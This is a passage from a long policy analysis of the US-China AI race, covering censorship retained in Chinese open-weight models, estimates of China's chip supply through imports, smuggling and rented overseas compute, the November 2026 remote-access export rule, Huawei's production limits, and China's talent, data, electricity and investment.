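Many governments that can afford surveillance cameras can't staff a modern intelligence service. With AGI, a poor dictatorship could buy the analysis as well as the cameras. If the AGI ran in Chinese data centers, Beijing could see what its customers were doing and threaten to cut them off, so exports would bring it influence as well as income. An open-weight AGI wouldn't give Beijing that influence, but any dictator with enough chips could run it. An American lead would help only if American companies kept people like the consultant in Mali away from their best models.

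### Censorship that travels with the model

Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad, and their weights retain part of the political training that makes them acceptable in China. Someone in Nairobi who downloads DeepSeek's R1 and runs it on their own computer avoids the filters in DeepSeek's app, but the model may still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square or may give the Party's version of events.

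For most business uses, this hardly matters, because customers rarely ask a hotel's booking assistant about Xinjiang. It matters more when someone builds a general chatbot, a tutor or a news summary on a Chinese model, especially in countries where few other models handle the local language well. A chatbot that people consult every day already has an audience, which Spamouflage never found. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build AI could gain influence over opinion, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

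Removing the censorship from R1 is a modest job for an AI company, but a school or a small firm is unlikely to attempt it. When Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025, it identified about 300 subjects that China censors and collected some 40,000 questions about them in several languages. The company reported that the retrained model answered freely and reasoned about as well as before.

Retraining may also leave traces of the original censorship. In 2025, Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of Perplexity's model answered political questions openly, but refused some of them again after being compressed, which developers routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Slanted answers would be even harder to remove than refusals, because a developer would first have to suspect that, for example, the model consistently described Taiwan's government a little less favorably than Beijing's.

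## China's supply of AI chips

Most of the Chinese models now used abroad were trained on American-designed chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. How soon a Chinese company could build AGI therefore depends on how many of these chips it can still get and how quickly China can replace them with its own.

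### Why compute is the limit

People call compute the binding limit on Chinese AI because it runs out before the other inputs. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, China matches or leads the United States in engineering talent and energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs found that customers in China were filling new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce, according to World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026). If buildings or power were scarcer than chips, the new space would probably fill immediately.

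The shortage matters much less to people who only use AI. The founder of a Chinese education company says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few companies making AI applications train their own models, and that the ones that do don't need very powerful hardware. A police force that wants software to read messages is in much the same position, so chip controls may do little to prevent the repression that current models make possible.

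### How many chips China has

Nobody publishes a full count, so analysts add up estimates for four sources: chips made in China, legal imports, smuggling, and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total. A ChinaTalk colleague then estimated that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million for the work they were doing. He said this estimate took much more guesswork, so the close match may be luck.

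In October 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put China's supply higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The two counts come from different groups using different methods, so the gap between them does not measure growth. In IFP's count, rented computing made up nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips another fifth. Domestic chips and legal imports together made up the rest, a little over half, or about 2.7 million.

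Estimates of the US lead over China in computing power also vary. 80,000 Hours gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts the ratio at about six, comparing the chips installed in the United States with all those Chinese firms can use, including rented ones.

H100-equivalents also overstate the performance of Chinese chips, because they measure a chip's theoretical speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three quarters of the H100's rated speed at the 16-bit calculations common in training. But Goldman Sachs estimates that servers with the 910B or 910C produce a sixth to a third as much text per day as those with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

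### Legal imports that Beijing does not want

Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's best chips until the US restricted exports in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions that stayed within the limits. One of them, the H20, added about 220,000 H100-equivalents to China's supply before the US restricted it too in April 2025. The US agreed to allow sales again that July, but the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

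The H200 matches the H100 in raw computing power but has more memory. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell it to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sellers must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. They must also identify who will use the chips and prevent anyone else from using them remotely.

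Beijing has in effect blocked these imports to make companies buy Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times, though a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and the government could let them in from there. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as highly uncertain. By late November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chip to China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

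Chinese companies want the H200 more than their government does. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to the US Commerce Department to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Beijing's import policy would not block the chips. The department returned the applications without acting on them.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The group estimated this in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain outside China and reach a buyer in China, so it should be possible to count the chips at either end.

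Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases made up nearly 90% of it. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the US server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of the smuggling had been discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

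At the other end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and its median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

Both results depend on guesses about activity nobody has seen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then averaged random draws from the two estimates, which narrowed the range without adding any evidence. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026),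 a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify direct purchases by universities and research institutes as one likely route for restricted Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, whereas IFP puts their share at a fifth. Most of this difference comes from the totals they divide by. Epoch AI's numbers imply that China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding its median of 660,000 smuggled ones gives about 1.9 million, of which the smuggled chips are 35%. A fifth of IFP's 4.6 million is about 900,000, which is more than Epoch AI's median. But IFP's total includes about a million H100-equivalents of rented compute, which Epoch AI leaves out. Without that, IFP's share for smuggling rises to about a quarter. The rest of the difference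 probably comes from IFP's later date and its different estimates of the other sources of compute.

Epoch AI's estimates of the share of AI computing power inside China that had been smuggled in by the end of 2025 range from about a fifth to more than half, so estimates of what stopping smuggling would achieve are also very uncertain. The US government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had begun using technology to track where its chips are.

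### Rented computing abroad

Renting chips in foreign data centers was the easiest way around the controls because it was generally considered legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that cloud companies were investing over $21 billion in data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing under five- to seven-year contracts. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through foreign cloud services. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have had reasons to allow this: it let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, protected American market share, and left the government something to threaten those companies with later.

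Estimates of how much of its supply China rents range from about a fifth to nearly a third. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the share at about a fifth in November 2026. ChinaTalk had estimated "more than a third" in April, but lowered the figure because it had built a new model of Chinese compute. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the share at about 30%. IFP expected it to rise to about a third by the end of 2027.

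Rented chips matter more for AGI than these shares suggest, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly what Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Rented chips are also much easier to find than smuggled ones, because three sites in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

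### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department posted an interim final rule on remote access. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States that gives Chinese-headquartered companies, or their foreign subsidiaries, more than a set amount of computing power. An interim final rule takes effect before the government has considered public comments.

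The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. The government calculates a chip's total by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a total of about 15,832, so a data center can provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 758 H100s before the rule applies. With Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is 333 chips, according to the National Law Review (2026). CSIS put the largest American training runs at about 100,000 chips in 2025, so the exemption is less than 1% of what a frontier developer needed even then.

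Chip sellers have to find out who a data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't say, the government presumes the seller knew about a violation. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses unless the buyer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with its own exceptions. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have reportedly paused some deliveries to ByteDance and Baidu as a result.

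The rule has been in force since 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. The government will judge applications case by case and has not said what it will consider, so it is not yet clear whether it will refuse most of them.

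The rule has two obvious gaps. It does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still try to rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people. One company, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites. ByteDance needs computing to recommend TikTok videos, and an inspector would find it hard to tell whether the company was also training a language model.

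The rule might not survive a legal challenge either. Commerce had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export. WilmerHale notes that Commerce had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on rented computing that the House passed in January, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Commerce now claims that a 2023 rule already covered data centers used mainly by one Chinese company. If that is right, some of the contracts that the Carnegie Endowment called "perfectly legal" in May were violations from the start.

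That bill had not become law by mid-November. Other bills before Congress would let legislators block chip sales to China, require exported chips to report their location, and restrict chipmaking tools further. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

Two days after Commerce posted the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive warned that the company might scale back its long-term data center plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. These effects were on new capacity, and existing data centers had not yet reached their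 February deadline.

Smaller developers have more to lose from the new rule. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and make money from other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have to keep releasing models to attract investment. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites someone familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that if the company lost all its foreign computing, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late. The rule can't fully explain the delay, since the model was due in November and the rule took effect only on the 19th, but one source said the rule could delay the model until 2027.

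Chinese companies may rent chips in other countries, such as Japan or Kazakhstan, or through local firms in Europe and the United States that have no obvious link to China. Industry insiders doubt that the companies could find clusters large enough to train new models this way. Smuggled chips have also supplied several large clusters inside China, but far fewer than developers want.

### What China can make

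The job of supplying China with AI chips now falls mostly to Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips and is the country's leading maker of AI processors. Huawei depends on two other Chinese companies: SMIC, which manufactures the processors, and CXMT, which is trying to make the memory they need.

SMIC's main problem is lithography, the process of printing circuits on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the most advanced machines and cannot sell them to China. With older machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and creates more defects. In 2025, less than half of its advanced chips reportedly worked, compared with about 90% of TSMC's. According to the Asia Society, SMIC's newer process is estimated to cost 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and to produce about a third as many working chips from the same number of attempts.

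Memory is currently an even tighter limit. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to it that supply data fast enough to keep it running at full speed. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun making HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable.

Epoch AI concludes that HBM is the main obstacle to Huawei's production. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, it would reach about 11%. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a similar estimate from IFP that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

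Past production also overstates how many AI chips China can make alone. TSMC is estimated to have made over two million of the main components for Huawei's Ascend 910B after the export controls began, which Huawei obtained by ordering through other companies. TSMC says it followed the rules, and it stopped supplying the Chinese firm involved.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them, and says that some of its clusters approach the performance of the best American hardware. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. As CSIS argued, only one Chinese developer needs enough chips for China to reach AGI first. But if Huawei's clusters stay at this scale, that developer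 would find it hard to match the biggest American training runs with Chinese chips alone.

Software is a further obstacle. Nvidia's programming tools are twelve years older than Huawei's, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented. By mid-2025, the models that Huawei was known to have trained on Ascend chips had used only several thousand at a time. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the project. If V5 is close to the frontier, it will be the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can train such models, though it would not show that Huawei can make enough chips for everyone else.

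### How China can supply itself and still have few chips

UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei might produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. The two forecasts could both be right, because UBS's covers only the Chinese market and Nvidia sells worldwide.

Domestic companies' market share can also rise because imports fall. Suppose China obtained 100 units of computing in 2025, 40 domestic and 60 imported. If domestic production stayed the same and imports dropped to 4, domestic companies would supply 91% of the market, but China would be getting less than half as much new computing as before. UBS presumably expects domestic production to grow, but its forecast could come true even if Chinese developers were desperately short of chips.

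Domestic makers look even stronger if you count processors instead of computing power. Goldman Sachs expects them to make over half of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2026, but it says their chips deliver only 10% to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones and cost two to four times as much for the same computing. TrendForce puts domestic chips at nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. These firms evidently define the market differently, so their percentages are a poor guide to how fast China is catching up.

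Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Everbright Securities estimates that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market in 2025, about half the share that UBS attributes to domestic companies. If Huawei's domestic competitors together produced as much computing power as Huawei does, China's total would still be less than 8% of Nvidia's in 2026.

### Do the controls slow China or make it self-sufficient?

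Critics usually object that export controls force China to build a chip industry it would otherwise not need. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American computing. Geopolitical Monitor argues that the controls delay a Chinese chip industry but also make one inevitable.

This is partly true. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia whenever they could get it, which left Huawei with fewer customers and less chance to fix its software. After the November rule, Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese developers would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. But selling more American chips would probably not stop the Chinese effort. China's government named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the main controls, and to promote self-reliance it discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed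 them.

Rhodium Group estimates the effect of the choice under two scenarios. In the looser one, Chinese companies can rent American chips, but only through large US cloud companies. In the stricter one, the United States closes off remote access, stops most smuggling and withdraws H200 licenses. The figures below are how many times more computing power the United States would have than China.

| | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry struggles | 2030, if it grows quickly |
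|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the United States a bigger advantage in every column. But if Huang is right, strict controls would also make China's chip industry more likely to grow quickly. In the case most favorable to his argument, the industry struggles under loose controls and grows quickly under strict ones. The American advantage in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it is still twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold under loose ones.

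Even on assumptions that favor the critics, the export controls help the United States for the next few years, and any harm comes later. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, as Amodei expects, China will probably still be short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so China is unlikely to become self-sufficient in time. If AGI takes until 2040, China may by then make all the chips it needs, and Washington would have little left to withhold. A few years of extra computing power also matter far more if self-improving AI gives the leader a decisive advantage, as Anthropic believes, than if AI's effects are gradual, as Huang and Jeffrey Ding expect.

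## Talent, data, electricity and money in China

People who expect China to catch up despite its shortage of chips usually point to its abundance of engineers, data on 1.4 billion people, electricity or state money. Any of these could help a developer get more chips or need fewer of them. An advantage that does neither might still help China use AI, but would do much less to help a Chinese company build AGI first.

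### Where the researchers work

The latest count of leading AI researchers found more in China than in the United States. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, traced about 40% of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in machine learning. Of those traced, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

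Ma and Yang define a researcher's origin as the country where they took their first degree. By that definition, 57% of the researchers came from China and 13% from the United States. Of those from China, 69% now work there, up from 57% in 2022. These numbers imply that about 39% of all the researchers took their first degree in China and work there. Since 41% work in China in total, China has built this workforce almost entirely from its own graduates. China has created a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes little success in attracting foreigners.

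Counting researchers at a conference is an imperfect guide to who might build AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their most valuable research secret, so their best people may not be counted. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States is still home to more AI talent than any other country.

### Who returns and who never leaves

Most Chinese researchers who had settled in America stayed, despite much talk of departures. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started with 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had first degrees from China and were at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

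This is good evidence against a mass return of established researchers, but it leaves out younger people who might once have gone to America and now stay in China. The share of Chinese-educated researchers at Chinese institutions rose from 37% in the 2019 data to 69% in 2025. The later sample is much larger and probably less selective, which may explain some of the rise. More recent emigrants also seem more likely to return. The Business Times' *归国者* (2026) cites an analysis by The Economist of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees. In 2019, 12% of them had gone back to China, compared with 28% in 2025.

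Carnegie's widely reported 30-to-1 ratio compares Chinese-educated researchers in the United States with American-educated researchers in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one made the reverse move, which could easily be misread as including returnees. Someone who studied in Beijing, worked at Google and went home does not count as a reverse move, so the ratio shows only that few American-educated researchers move to China.

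DeepSeek is the best-studied case of a developer that depends on staff trained in China. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the researchers who wrote its seven main papers, a group that numbered 356 by June 2026. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 had never held a position outside China. A Chinese company can evidently get close to the frontier mostly with people who never studied or worked at an American university or company.

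Foreign experience still seems to matter among DeepSeek's top researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers have had purely Chinese careers, and the 80 authors with any US affiliation are the most cited group. But many US stays were short. The first version of Johnston and Zegart's study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the US.

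Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they treat this as an American failure to retain talent. The inference is weak because their sample consisted of people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Sheehan and Zhuang measured retention much better by starting with people in America and following them.

### Pay, and what researchers can do without chips

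Several researchers who returned now have important jobs. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead research at ByteDance's AI arm, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, founded Moonshot. Three headhunting firms told the Financial Times they had moved more than 30 researchers from the United States to China in 12 months, up from a handful the year before, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*.

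Thirty people is a small number, but one senior researcher who knows which experiments failed at Google could save ByteDance from repeating them. Failed experiments use a lot of computing power, so hiring such people can help make up for having fewer chips.

Estimates of Chinese pay vary widely. Qian puts it at roughly an eighth of what American laboratories pay. Ma says it is now fairly close to Silicon Valley pay, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). A Beijing headhunter in Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* says some clients let him match or exceed a candidate's American salary.

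These claims are probably about different people. A company may match Google's offer to one star researcher and pay its others far less. The Business Times reports offers of 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $300,000 to $450,000) for technical managers, which is generous but far below the $100 million packages Meta offered in 2025. Chinese developers also employ fewer people. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

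The chip shortage makes these people less productive. A researcher with little computing power can test fewer ideas, which Qian gives as one reason Chinese companies struggle to recruit from America. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that engineers lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then leading Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of its resources, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount of computing to research. Lin saw at most a 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years, according to Mint.

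Good researchers can do more with the available chips. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides part of the model into groups of parameters and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek has also changed attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, by developing a form that uses only some of the earlier text. Chan thinks Chinese companies concentrate on such methods largely out of necessity.

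But Chinese developers publish many of these methods, so American developers can use them too. If a technique halves the computing a model needs and everyone adopts it, a company with six times as many chips as its rival still has six times the effective computing power. To close the gap this way, Chinese researchers would have to keep finding better methods than the Americans and keep them secret. That would mean giving up some of the openness that has made their models popular.

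### Why American immigration policy matters

The United States depends heavily on Chinese-educated researchers. According to Qian, they made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the country in 2025. Combined with the Carnegie figures, this implies that they are about 12% of the whole sample. Nobody expects them all to move to China, but if they did, the US share of leading researchers would fall from 34% to about 22%, and China's would rise from 41% to about 53%. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a summary of The Economist's reporting, half the staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory are Chinese, and about 15% of the team behind GPT-5 have Chinese degrees.

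The US government restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions involved in China's military programs, because it fears that they will take technology home. Refusing a visa may prevent that, but it may also keep a talented researcher in China, where DeepSeek is the obvious employer. If this happens often enough, the visa policy works against the purpose of the chip controls.

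Fewer researchers and students appear to be moving to the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. An official at Tsinghua University, quoted by VietNamNet, says that about 20% of its engineering graduates apply for American doctorates, down from 50% before the pandemic.

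Yet the Carnegie study found that the share of researchers working in America who were educated in China rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Both could be true, since many of the people in the study chose to study or work in America years ago. The effects of recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding may take time to appear.

Beijing also makes it harder for people to leave. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta later tried to buy it. Chinese authorities investigated the deal and reportedly barred the company's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. Such bans keep some people in China, but they also give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return. Ma warns that incentives work much better than restrictions.

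China's advantage in talent could grow because its researchers are young. According to VnEconomy, 47% of its leading AI researchers are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries. Few of today's students will be leading major projects if AGI arrives in 2028, but they could matter a great deal if it takes until 2040.

### Why so many people produce so little useful text

China's 1.4 billion people and vast surveillance system don't give it an obvious advantage in training data, because a language model first learns from text (a stage called pre-training) and most of what the state collects is of little use for that. For example, a record of which car passed a checkpoint in Urumqi can help the police find the driver, but it doesn't teach a model to write software.

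China has relatively little public text online despite its large population. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, because Chinese people do much of their writing on platforms such as WeChat and Rednote, which outside companies cannot search automatically. Tencent can in principle train models on WeChat text, but it has little reason to share it with Alibaba or DeepSeek. Qian concludes that Chinese and American developers pre-train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

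Government records are scattered too. According to Lingua Sinica, departments must classify their data by whether it is safe to share, and can refuse another department's request if they explain why in writing. Beijing is trying to remove such obstacles, so this may become less of a problem.

Censorship also reduces the value of Chinese text by removing criticism and leaving official language. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, documents that closely resemble state-coordinated media make up only 1.64% of the Chinese text in the CulturaX dataset, but 24% of the documents that mention plenums, the major meetings of the party's Central Committee. But censorship removes very little that a model needs for mathematics or programming.

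### The data that developers now want

Raw text is also becoming less important. In post-training, developers train a pre-trained model further to follow instructions, reason and complete tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will use 55% by late 2026. It expects pre-training's share to fall from 67% to 7% over the same period.

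Much of post-training takes place in practice environments. One might contain a copy of a spreadsheet program, an accounting task and software that checks the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces whatever led to success. To build these environments, a developer needs accountants, programmers and other experts who can design realistic tasks and foresee how a model might pass the check without doing the task properly, and millions of hours of street video can't replace their expertise.

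China's industry for this kind of data is young. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited several Chinese developers in 2026 and describes them in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* as perfectly set up to be fast followers. But in a passage quoted by bayesiansapien (2026), he calls the data industry "relatively poor quality" and says researchers spend a meaningful amount of time building environments themselves. China has plenty of accountants and programmers, so this weakness should be easier to fix than the shortage of chips. Distillation can fill part of the gap in the meantime.

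Even excellent environments would not remove the need for chips, because a model that attempts a task ten thousand times uses computing power on every attempt.

China may have a data advantage in robotics. A robot has to learn how objects move and how much force to use, and the internet contains little of that information. Chan testified that local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to generate this data. The advantage could matter a lot if AGI has to learn from the physical world, as Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao believe. If AGI instead comes from models that write code and do research, the advantage will matter mainly afterward, when someone wants the AGI to run police robots or factories.

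### When police data helps a company

Facial recognition is one good example of the Chinese state's data helping AI companies. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared companies that won contracts from police forces with many surveillance cameras to companies that won them from forces with few. The companies with access to more video later developed more commercial software. This comparison helps separate the effect of the data from that of the money and prestige that any government contract brings.

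The police in effect subsidized these companies with data. The companies needed huge numbers of pictures of faces, preferably several of each person, and the police had more of these than any private company could easily collect. What a company learned from police video could also improve its products for shops or banks.

The state has much less of the scarce data needed for a general language model than it had for facial recognition. It holds court files, medical records and intercepted messages, but developers can already get ordinary text elsewhere, and few government files contain difficult tasks with answers that software can check. Facial recognition also needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so a shortage of chips was less likely to hold back facial recognition companies.

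The finding probably does apply to language models built for the police. A model trained on interrogation records and old case files could learn how officers decide whom to investigate. Government data may therefore help repression more than it improves China's chances of reaching AGI first.

### What cheap electricity can do

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that China generates less per person and that industry uses almost two thirds of its electricity. Neither point is very relevant to AI, because a data center needs only enough power at its own site. The stronger objection is that having more electricity doesn't give China more chips.

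The main benefit of cheap power is that it makes inefficient chips less expensive to run. Goldman Sachs's estimate was that Chinese chips deliver 10% to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, and cost two to four times as much for the same computing. Suppose a developer wants the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and that:

- an H100 costs $25,000 and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment;
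- electricity costs $0.05 per kilowatt-hour;
- the chips run all year.

| | Nvidia chips | Chinese chips, 30% as efficient | Chinese chips, 10% as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 140 megawatts | 467 megawatts | 1,400 megawatts |
| Electricity per year | $61 million | $204 million | $613 million |

Even in the worst case, the data center would use only about 0.1% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China generates each year. Using Chinese chips would add about $140 million to $550 million to the annual electricity bill, but the chips would cost an extra $2.5 billion to $7.5 billion. China can easily afford the power. Making enough chips is harder, especially since a developer needs more of them when each one is weaker.

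Cheap power is most useful for running finished models. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI guesses that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for this but rarely for pre-training large models. A ministry could run a censorship model on thousands of inefficient Huawei chips without worrying much about the electricity bill.

Electricity could affect who reaches AGI first if the United States ran short of it. American companies would then own chips they could not power, and their advantage in chips would shrink even if China made no more of its own.

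### Comparing the money

China is much further behind in private money than in talent. UBS estimates that the country's leading internet companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American counterparts, according to Mint. This spending covers buildings, servers and other long-lasting assets, and not all of it is for AI.

Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years averages about $18 billion a year. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, an average of more than $160 billion each.

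Capital spending figures understate the Chinese effort because they exclude the computing that Chinese companies rent. When ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, the owner of the data center records the capital spending and ByteDance records a running cost. The US figures are less affected because the largest American companies own many of their data centers. Rented computing is up to a third of China's supply, so including it could raise the Chinese figure significantly, but it would not close a tenfold gap.

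Private investment in AI companies in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of nearly twelve to one, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2025. Adding these figures to capital spending would count some money twice, because a startup may use its investors' money to rent servers that a cloud company has already counted as capital spending. The figures also leave out AI spending that companies fund from their own profits, as DeepSeek's parent hedge fund did.

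Stock market listings show a similar contrast. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, together raised a little over $1 billion in Hong Kong in January 2026, while Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion in November.

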